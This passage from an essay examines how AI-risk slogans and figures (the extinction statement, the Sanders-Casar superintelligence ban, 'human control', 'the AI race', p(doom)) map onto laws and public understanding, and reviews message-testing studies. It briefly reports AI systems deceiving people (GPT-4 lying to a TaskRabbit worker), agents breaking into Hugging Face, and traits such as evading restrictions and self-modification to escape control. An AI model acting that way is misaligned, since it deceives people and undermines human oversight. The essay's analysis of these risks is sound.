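A campaigner can leave a word vague and let the audience interpret it, but a legislator who wants to punish people for breaking a rule has to settle what the word covers. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly bans cars, but somebody has to decide whether it also bans bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. A "No vehicles" sign is good enough for most visitors, but it leaves out the details that matter to a parent who has been fined over a toy car.

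The replacement test has a different target question for a law than for a speech about AI. The speech usually tells people what to worry about, while the law has to settle who may build what. So a slogan can be a caricature in the speech and a myth once people take it as a description of the law.

### Extinction in one sentence

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

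The signatories gave no probability, date or mechanism, so people who feared an engineered virus and people who feared a disobedient machine could both sign. They also didn't call for any particular action, which helps to explain how people building the most powerful systems could sign the statement and continue their work. The statement is still enough to show that leading figures in the field take extinction seriously, but it is almost no help to a government deciding what to do. Even the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war gives little guidance, since governments fight pandemics with vaccines and limit nuclear weapons with treaties and inspectors.

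An earlier and more specific open letter, from March 2023, called on laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and many others went further and called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, quotes both appeals.

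The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition and sets conditions for lifting it, but does not say who would judge whether those conditions had been met. If scientists stay as divided on AI risk as they are now, a prohibition that lasts until they agree could be permanent in practice. The statement also does not define where superintelligence begins, so it is unclear what companies could still build.

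Sanders's bill of March 2026 avoided that problem by regulating data centres, which are much easier to define than superintelligence and which inspectors can find. The draft text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), begins its findings with the experts' warnings of catastrophe and would halt the construction of new data centres. But the signatories had asked for a ban on superintelligence, and a data centre can serve existing chatbots as easily as it can train a dangerous new model.

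### What a ban on superintelligence would ban

In September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House of Representatives, addressed the definition of superintelligence in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. Sanders gave the public a simpler message, comparing AI development to racing towards a cliff, where "you hit the brakes".

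Sanders and Casar changed their definition of artificial superintelligence within three weeks. Their summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill they introduced on 23 September covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

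Suppose officials test a system on 100 tasks, and it does better than people on 40, equally well on 15 and worse on 45. The early version would ban it, because it matches or exceeds people on 55 tasks, which is surely a broad range. The later version would allow it, because it beats them on only 40, which isn't most. Neither version settles which people to compare it with. The same system might beat an ordinary adult on 80 of the tasks and a specialist in each field on 40. President Trump has made the word "superintelligence" vaguer still. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he said that week he would use it for AI in general, because the word "artificial" makes AI sound fake.

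If the warnings are right, a ban that took effect only once a superintelligence existed would come too late. The bill therefore also prohibits systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. These traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, get around restrictions and hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, and modify the system's own functions.

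"Could" is as open to interpretation here as it was in Jacob Coxon's post about AI killing everyone, and a list that requires only one trait covers many systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six traits is present in 20% of AI systems, independently of the others. A law that requires at least one trait would cover 74% of systems, while a law that required all six would cover fewer than one in 10,000.

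*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Its best evidence comes from the sponsors, who wrote in a press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the sponsors' list. Deceiving people is also on the list, and that may cover even older models. A prosecutor could call GPT-4's false excuse to the TaskRabbit worker in 2023 deception, while a defence lawyer would reply that the model had no intention to mislead anyone. A court, unlike an article about the incident, would have to settle that question before sending an engineer to prison.

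Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. This answers the charge that he wants to ban all AI, but not that he would ban the best models now on sale. The sponsors may not mind that result, since Casar says in a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that models are already too powerful for anyone to control properly. The release adds that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards. Some employees of AI companies agree that the danger justifies a ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential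 catastrophe for humanity".

This position is coherent, but "ban superintelligence" is then a poor name for it. If Reason has read the bill correctly, a voter who supports the slogan while picturing some future machine misunderstands what the law would prohibit. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Someone persuaded by this could simply say that the ban has to begin with some of today's systems.

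The temporary pause has a much clearer boundary. It would apply to systems whose training took 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each piece of text, so a model with 100 billion weights would reach the limit after about 17 trillion pieces:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵

A company can do this calculation before it starts training. But the limit measures the computing used to train a model, not what it can do, and better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. The limit is also lower than the phrase "the most advanced AI" suggests. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice as many operations as the limit.

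Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry and wants a federal AI agency, opposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on the day Sanders announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts Sanders's post on X, which called for an immediate global pause, as "a defensible subset of the bill". He objects to the rest, a permanent and unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI, and thinks its drafters are naive about how hard it is to measure what AI can do. Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre that would let companies build more capable and autonomous systems only after they showed an independent authority that they had sufficient control over them. Legislators would not have to define superintelligence, but the authority would have to decide how much control is sufficient.

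An imprecise definition also does less harm when the legal consequences are milder. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 appears to describe superintelligence in similarly broad terms. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* mentions long autonomous operation, matching or exceeding human cognition in most domains, and possible self-modification to escape control. But the bill would set up a government testing programme, so a company wrongly covered by the definition would face an unnecessary test rather than a prison sentence.

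By November Casar had an even shorter message, "Ban RSI", and had proposed a "skinny bill" against it. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Reason points out that the term appears only once in the September bill, without a definition. In a letter quoted in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the UK's AI Security Institute used it for AI that builds more capable AI "without any human involvement". A ban in that sense might affect no company today, and a company might be able to comply by giving one employee an approval button. A ban on AI that greatly accelerates AI research, like the one in the September bill, might already cover what Anthropic does, if METR's estimate of the company's speed-up is right.

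### Who is in control of what

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for an international agreement. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and the public should have confidence that AI is a force for good.

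The AI Security Institute had just warned Burnham in a letter that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently behaves as its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). If "control" means that AI reliably does what people want, no developer can promise it today, and a strict rule would stop the release of new models. If it means that somebody can switch a system off, most companies will say they already comply. Burnham could state the principle without choosing between these meanings, but whoever drafts the agreement will have to choose one.

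So far, Burnham has committed the British government to seeking an agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027 and to publishing proposed standards before the group's next meeting. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, and his government's budget included another £500 million for work such as testing AI and defending public services against cyberattacks. Companies have been asked to be transparent. None of these measures requires developers to keep control of their AI systems.

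Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had discussed the same subject in Shenzhen earlier that month, and the two governments described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

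| Speaker | What it applies to | What people must keep | Binding duty so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham | All AI systems | Control, including the ability to step in | None for developers |
| Chinese government | AI in general | Control | None announced |
| Bessent | Military decisions made with AI | Involvement | None in writing |
| Trump | Not specified | "Joint guardrails" | None announced |

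Involvement can mean much less than control. An officer who has to approve a target every 20 seconds is involved in 180 decisions an hour but can't check many of them. The Chinese wording is stronger and broader, but it doesn't specify which humans should have control. A government that used AI to watch its citizens could keep the AI under human control at every moment, even though the citizens would have no control over it. People could also keep the ability to switch off every machine and still lose their influence over the economy, as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, because switching the machines off would have become too expensive.

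Vague language has a use in diplomacy. Rivals who could never agree on inspections may agree on a sentence, which gives their officials something to work on. "Humans must stay in control" is a fair summary of what the governments say they want, but readers would be wrong to conclude that the governments have arranged to keep control.

### The race

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was well ahead of China. A Senate resolution from November 2025, listed in Congress Docket's *S.Res. 490*, affirms the importance of achieving and maintaining American "dominance" in AI. PJ Media's *Sen. Bernie Sanders Calls for a Pause* (2025), a conservative opinion piece, argues that the first nation to develop human-level general AI will gain an enormous advantage, and ranks this race above the one to build the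 atomic bomb. Sanders also describes a race, but one that ends at a cliff.

It's not obvious that AI development has a finish line, as a race does, or that whoever crossed it first would win for good. The Senate resolution calls for maintaining dominance, which would be unnecessary after a permanent win. The atomic bomb is also an awkward precedent, because the United States tested one in 1945 and the Soviet Union followed in 1949. Coming first mattered a great deal during those four years, but it didn't settle the rivalry.

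The best argument for a decisive winner is that AI can speed up AI research, so a small lead might grow. Suppose one country is six months ahead and its AI starts to multiply its pace of progress by 1.7, the figure that the *AI 2027* forecasters inferred for Anthropic. If its rival gets no such help, after a year the gap has grown to 14.4 months of progress at the old pace. If the rival instead reaches the same stage six months later and gets the same boost, the gap at that point is 10.2 months of progress at the old pace. The rival can now cover that in six months, so the lead has stopped growing in calendar time. Whether anyone wins therefore depends on how quickly others catch up with each advance, which the word "race" does not specify.

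Whether countries should race at all also depends on how much better it is to come first. In a hypothetical example, two equally matched countries can each be careful or hurry. If both are careful, there is a 5% chance of a disaster that leaves them with nothing. If only one hurries, it always comes first, but the chance of disaster rises to 12%. If both hurry, the chance is 20%. The table shows the average result for a country under two sets of invented prizes.

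| What the country and its rival do | First place worth 10, second 2 | First place worth 6.2, second 5.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| The country hurries, its rival is careful | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| The country is careful, its rival hurries | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Both hurry | 4.8 | 4.8 |

When the prizes are unequal, each country does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and get 4.8 each instead of 5.7. Each does better by being careful when the prizes are nearly equal. Leaders who believe that "whoever wins, wins" are in effect assuming the unequal prizes in the middle column. If both sides believe it, both will hurry, even if the last column is closer to the truth.

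The message has some basis, though. American and Chinese companies do compete, and each government has reason to fear what a hostile power could do with much better AI. Marcus, a critic of the industry, thinks a unilateral ban would guarantee that the United States fell behind. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement, and his bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement. "The AI race" is a reasonable caricature for explaining why neither country wants to stop alone. It becomes a myth when people use it to argue that no agreement is possible, because two competitors who both fear a disaster have something to negotiate about.

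### Studies of the stories governments hear

Researchers have studied such messages as "sociotechnical imaginaries", Sheila Jasanoff's term for shared public visions of the future that technology should bring. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three: the fear of extinction, the wish to accelerate AI, and the criticism that AI already harms disadvantaged people. They chose one text for each, from MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). For each text, they asked what future it describes, whose interests and values it favours, how it presents science, and how much room it leaves for people to change course.

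Oldenburg and Papyshev concluded that all three present the path of AI as largely predetermined, which could lead policymakers to overlook more moderate options. Their evidence only partly supports this conclusion. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt AI development, and DAIR thinks communities can refuse harmful systems, so both evidently believe people have a choice. Three texts also can't represent three movements, as Oldenburg and Papyshev recognise when they call their analysis a snapshot. A close reading of manifestos can't establish that any official acted on them, either.

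Two earlier studies looked at government policy more directly. Bareis and Katzenbach read the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four present AI as inevitable and disruptive but draw different conclusions from this. Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act and found that different groups described the problem in distinct and often conflicting ways. Neither study shows whether a message changed a law, because that would also require knowing what legislators would have done without it.

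The term "AI" can itself be vague. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) complains that politicians apply it to everything from self-driving cars to systems for booking a restaurant table, and cites a German report which found that public bodies often described ordinary software as AI. The article is a conceptual critique with examples, so it doesn't measure how common this is, and Rehak's low opinion of what language models can do is out of date. But the complaint matters for legislation, because a rule for "AI" that covers restaurant bookings will either burden people who pose no danger or be too weak for those who do.

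### Numbers as messages

In April 2016 The Atlantic reported that a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), by the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman, traced the claim to its source. About one American in 9,395, or roughly 0.01%, dies in a crash each year. The magazine took its extinction risk from a report by the Global Priorities Project, which had used a figure of 0.1% a year from the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change.

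The Stern Review had assumed that figure, rather than estimated it, to decide how much weight to give the welfare of future generations. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, the chance that anyone will be alive in a century to enjoy a benefit is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so the benefit counts for about 90% of its full value. If the assumed chance were 1% a year, the benefit would count for only 37%.

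The Global Priorities Project wrote in its report that the Stern Review had "suggested" the figure, which was technically true. It then called the figure an "estimate" in a large quotation on a page of its own, and The Atlantic based its story on that. After a critic on Tumblr pointed out the mistake, the Project published a correction and got the magazine to do the same. (The magazine's correction gave the figure as .01, ten times too high.) Sandman recalls a similar case from 2004, when an American health economist put assumptions about a flu pandemic into a computer program, and journalists reported the resulting 2 to 7.4 million deaths as a prediction.

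Sandman thinks the mistake did little damage to the report's main point, that people should take precautions against unlikely catastrophes as they do against car crashes. That seems right, because the case for precautions doesn't require the risk of a catastrophe to be ten times that of a crash. But the comparison was a myth for readers who wanted to know which was more likely to kill them, because the crash figure came from counting deaths, while an economist had chosen the catastrophe figure because they needed an input.

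People who work on AI often state a "p(doom)", their probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Unlike Stern's figure, this is meant as an estimate, but it is a personal judgement rather than a measured frequency, since humanity has never died out. It shows how worried the speaker is and whether they consider the danger negligible, but it is much less informative if they don't specify what counts as doom, by when, and under what conditions. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction if superintelligence is built, and a 30% chance that it will be built within ten years, puts the chance of extinction by that route at 3%. A headline could report either 10% or 3% as that person's p(doom).

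Two people can also give the same estimate of AI risk for opposite reasons. One may think alignment is 90% likely to succeed and expect nothing from a ban, while the other thinks a ban is 90% likely and expects nothing from alignment. If neither sees any other way to avoid catastrophe, both will put the risk at 10%, but the first would spend money on research and the second on a treaty. A politician who hears only the number can't tell which of these the speaker would fund.

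Some regulators work with probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one serious accident to a reactor's core in 10,000 years of operation, and engineers can estimate the risk partly from records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. Nobody has comparable records for the ways people might lose control of AI. That is presumably one reason why Sanders and Casar's plan for a pause specifies a number of training operations rather than a probability of doom.

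## What simplified messages do to audiences, and whether good effects excuse false ones

Walsh and Currie define myths and caricatures by their effect on people's understanding. Most arguments about how to describe AI risk rest on guesses about such effects. Critics of extinction warnings suspect that these warnings distract the public from harms AI is already causing, while campaigners disagree about which warnings will move people. Since 2024, several teams have tested messages on ordinary people. Some of these researchers also campaign on the issue, which is a reason to look closely at what they asked, though it doesn't make their results wrong.

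### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest of these tests. The two political scientists ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people from an online panel, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI catastrophes, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

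The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still rated as more likely than extinction.

The second experiment found a hint of distraction, as people who had read about catastrophes rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives even if no headline had any effect. After they corrected for this, the drop fell just short of significance. They repeated the test with 4,800 new participants and found a change of 0.11 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero.

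This is good evidence that a few headlines don't crowd out other worries within a few minutes. Years of coverage might have a different effect, and institutions might respond differently from individuals. A voter can worry about two things at once more easily than a small government office can work on both. As Freire and colleagues point out, the result doesn't show whether talk of extinction affects funding, regulators' attention or the choice of experts. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviewed the wider debate and judged the claim of distraction largely unsupported, partly because attention to immediate harms had held steady or grown while people also discussed extinction. However, attention to immediate harms might have grown faster without that discussion.

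### Which messages move people

People can worry about extinction without doing anything about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) looked for messages that would make Americans sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers say openly that they want to mobilise the public, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to do so. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 people, three for each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

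A forced choice of this kind produces only a ranking, so one of the six petitions would come last even if everybody would gladly sign them all. The wording also mattered a good deal. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, in which someone complains that an AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. The three sentences about extinction may also be unrepresentative of what could be said about it. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute extinction's low score to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of personal experience of the danger. These explanations are plausible, but the test couldn't separate them. Since the study came out, Jacob Coxon's post about AI killing everyone has found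 an enormous audience, so extinction can evidently attract attention, whether or not that leads people to act.

Katja Grace and Nathan Young, who had written up ten arguments for AI risk, found that reading a single argument may do little to change people's estimates of the risk. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls, which Grace calls small and scrappy, of about 570 Americans in all. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to humanity's extinction or disempowerment, read one argument, and estimated again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points.

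In the first poll, each argument came with a few counterarguments underneath, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. The pollsters also included a control, which they introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity but which claimed only that AI would contribute a lot to music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, which is a reason to doubt that these polls measure how well the public follows an argument.

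*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, followed by questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people didn't change their answer.

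The size of the shift depended on what people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. People who knew more gave much the same estimates as people who knew less before the event, but lower ones afterwards.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they were far more worried beforehand than the AI researchers in a 2023 survey, whose median answer to a similar question was 5%. Nobody surveyed a comparable audience that heard a different talk. Some people may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of this. The gap between newcomers and experts is harder to explain as politeness, but ten experts are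 too few to support a firm conclusion.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the firm's search for a message in favour of safety rules. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen to a script. In July the firm tested the argument that catastrophe was worth worrying about because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard, and reported a sizable effect on both groups.

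Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or their scores. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the Hugging Face story can't be given all the credit. Still, it makes sense that people would believe an event more readily than an executive. But several participants brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and someone who thinks of the incident as a robot revolt has become more worried without learning much about why it happened.

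### Feeling informed

All of these researchers measured concern, confidence or support, whereas Walsh and Currie's test is about understanding. Understanding and concern can move in opposite directions. Of the arguments AI Impacts tried, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. It told participants that experts give extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, but their own estimates had started at an average of 24%. One reader of the results suggested that participants had moved towards the experts' number. If so, they had learned something true about what experts think, though a campaigner trying to raise concern would count the argument as a failure.

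A clear explanation can make people overconfident, so asking them whether they understand is no substitute for testing them. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an experiment in which people without medical training read arguments about medical questions, written either with many technical terms or with those terms put into everyday words. Readers of the easy version agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgement and were less inclined to ask an expert, although the medicine was equally complicated in both versions. Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues also studied 73 German adults, and Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, concluded that breezy, accessible science reporting can discourage readers from consulting experts.

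Video seems to have a similar effect. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) showed 179 students animated summaries of four psychology papers, in either plain or academic language. On a seven-point scale, the plain versions scored 5.16 for trustworthiness and the academic versions 4.56. Students' confidence that they could judge whether a study was sound was also higher with the plain versions, at 3.52 compared with 3.11. They weren't significantly more ready to make a decision without further information. Some of the added confidence may have been justified, since people who understand a summary can judge it better, but the researchers didn't test what the students had learned.

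For *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) made two short videos about force with the same narrator and drawings and nearly the same length. One was correct, and the other taught the misconception that a moving object stores force and stops when the force runs out, which fits what people see when they stop pedalling a bicycle. They then gave 149 trainee primary-school teachers a test in which every question had two right answers and two that would be right if the misconception were true.

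| | Correct video | Misleading video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers chosen | 63% | 50% |
| Misconceptions chosen | 35% | 65% |
| Sense of having understood (1 is highest, 5 lowest) | 1.71 | 1.66 |

Before the videos, both groups had chosen about a third of the misconceptions. Afterwards they felt equally well informed, so a survey that asked only whether the video had helped would not have revealed any problem with the misleading one. The trainees knew little physics, and their teachers had presumably given them no reason to distrust a video. Most people who read about AI likewise know little about the subject and have little reason to distrust what they read.

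Psychologists call a related mistake the illusion of explanatory depth. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers, and then write out step by step how a few of them work. Their ratings dropped after they tried. The overconfidence was greater for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or recipes. This may be partly because people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, a person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know which button to press. Hundreds of millions of people know how a chatbot works in the sense that they know how to use one.

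The illusion also affects subjects with political stakes. In the surveys reported in *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, over 70% of participants thought they could explain climate change, but only 41% could pick the scientifically accepted definition and explanation from short lists.

These findings suggest another way to read the Harvard survey. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity, and it may have been, but a good speaker would also raise the confidence of people who followed every sentence but couldn't reconstruct the argument afterward. Asking one or two questions about the argument's content would have helped show which had happened.

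### An experiment that could tell a caricature from a myth

Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's design would work for AI risk with few changes. Researchers could randomly give people one of three texts of equal length and difficulty. The first is the factory version of the paperclip story, in which a manager gives a careless order. The second is the corrected version, in which the AI picks up its aim in training without any such order. The third covers an unrelated topic, such as beekeeping. A parallel set of texts should test a reassuring message by comparing the claim that AI is "just autocomplete" with an equally short account that mentions the training after pre-training.

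All readers then take the same test. In one part, they say whether a very capable machine could pursue a worthless aim. In another, they read about an AI that did well in every trial but pursued something nobody wanted in a new setting, and they choose what the developers should have done. Two of the answers (word the order more precisely, have a lawyer read it) would work if the factory story were the whole truth. The other two (train the system in more varied settings, check what it has learned to pursue) address what went wrong. Readers also rate their concern, their confidence and their wish to read more.

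With invented results, the outcome might look like this:

| Text | Knows a capable machine could have a worthless aim | Picks a suitable remedy | Concern (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeping | 50% | 40% | 5.0 |
| Factory story | 80% | 25% | 6.5 |
| Corrected story | 80% | 60% | 6.5 |

On these figures, the factory story is a caricature for the question about aims, because readers of the corrected story do no better. It is a myth for the question about remedies, because its readers do worse than people who read an article about bees. The last column doesn't distinguish between the two stories, and most existing studies measure only what that column shows.

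Showing that something is a myth takes fewer people than showing that it is a caricature. Researchers need about 385 readers per text to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50% in correct answers. Showing that something is a caricature requires evidence that there is no important difference, and a small study that finds none may have missed one. Researchers need about 1,700 readers per text to be reasonably sure that the rates of correct answers for two texts are within five percentage points of each other. Hoes and Gilardi recruited enough people for six groups of that size.

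The scoring needs care because experts dispute several of the premises. No one knows whether superintelligence will arrive suddenly, so the test could instead ask whether researchers agree about it. They don't, so a text would lose marks for making readers think the matter is settled either way. Testing people again a month later would also be worthwhile, as would having them retell the story to a friend who then takes the test.

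Researchers who taught participants something false would have to correct it afterwards. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer gave the trainees who had seen the misleading video the right explanation and discussed with them how such videos mislead people. A campaigner who spreads a myth can't correct everyone who received it, because he has no list of who they are.

### Whether persuasion excuses a myth

Suppose the experiment came out as in the table, but the factory story raised concern twice as much as the corrected one, and voters then demanded a treaty that prevented a catastrophe. It would seem pedantic to complain that they had misunderstood inner misalignment. Walsh and Currie hold that myth-making is unjustified whatever else it achieves, but they were thinking of courses on Descartes and Locke, where an honest lecturer risks only losing some students' interest. Someone who believes that everyone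 may die will want a stronger reason to avoid myths than the standards of academic philosophy.

One reason not to excuse a false message for its good effects, which also applies in the classroom, is that those effects seldom depend on the falsehood. Engagious found in its first round that people supported all six policies it proposed, such as government testing and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so there was no need to frighten them with anything untrue.

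People also act on the reasons they are given. Voters who think the danger comes from careless orders will be satisfied by a law that makes companies word their instructions carefully. A falsehood can work in an emergency because there is only one thing to do. If a building is filling with gas, someone who shouts "Fire!" will get everyone out, and the shout is a caricature rather than a myth if the only question is whether to leave. The public's part in AI policy will last for years and is more like stopping the leak than leaving the building.

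If good effects justify a false alarm about AI, they also justify false reassurance. An executive who sincerely believes that AI will soon cure cancer, and that public alarm will delay the cure and let millions of people die, could use the same excuse to tell people that AI is just autocomplete. Both sides would be using a disputed forecast to decide what the public may know about the dispute. One can imagine a case in which a lie about AI saves the world, but the liar would have to be right about the danger, the remedy and the audience's reaction, and would also have to avoid being found out.

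In practice, communicators are usually tempted by something smaller than an outright lie. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend stories of harm that has already happened, such as the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had been talking to a chatbot. They explain that such stories work partly because people who can easily recall a case will think such cases are more common than they may be. Raine's story is true, and it is a fair answer to whether a chatbot can contribute to a death. But a campaign that relies on people misjudging how often this happens is using a myth, even if every sentence in it is accurate. The campaign could include what is known about the frequency and accept a somewhat weaker effect.

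Messages about jobs and children raise a different problem. Campaigners can truthfully tell parents that AI may harm their children, and many care about that harm for its own sake. But Trippenbach and colleagues also hope that such worries will create demand for measures against AI's larger risks. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots should be able to tell from reading it that it also asks for limits on AI training.

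Zack Davis's complaint about Duncan Sabien's drawing of shapes started an argument about simplified messages among people who mostly agree on the danger of AI. Davis worried that people who spend their time writing eloquent allegories for a mass audience may end up thinking in them, and never write the explanation that would satisfy specialists, whose support they would need for a treaty. He accepts some simplification, and gave *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to two mathematics professors because there was only time to convey that the danger existed. Sabien's colleague at MIRI replied that time is short for everyone, that appeals to intuition can move policymakers and the public, and that sceptical experts may stay unconvinced however long the debate continues. The arguments should still hold up under close examination.

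The reply is reasonable as a plan for spending one's working hours, but it doesn't explain how a policymaker reached through intuition can tell a sound appeal from an unsound one. Experts are most likely to notice the difference, which is a reason to keep trying to satisfy them even if they never sign anything.

Sabien promised never to tell people something false in order to lead them to a correct belief, or at least to say prominently that it was false but might be useful to imagine for a minute. This admirable rule would turn many myths into harmless thought experiments, but it can't help when writers believe what they say. Sabien thought the essay about the shapes was true, and most misleading accounts of AI probably come from people who believe them.

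### Honesty, effectiveness and openness

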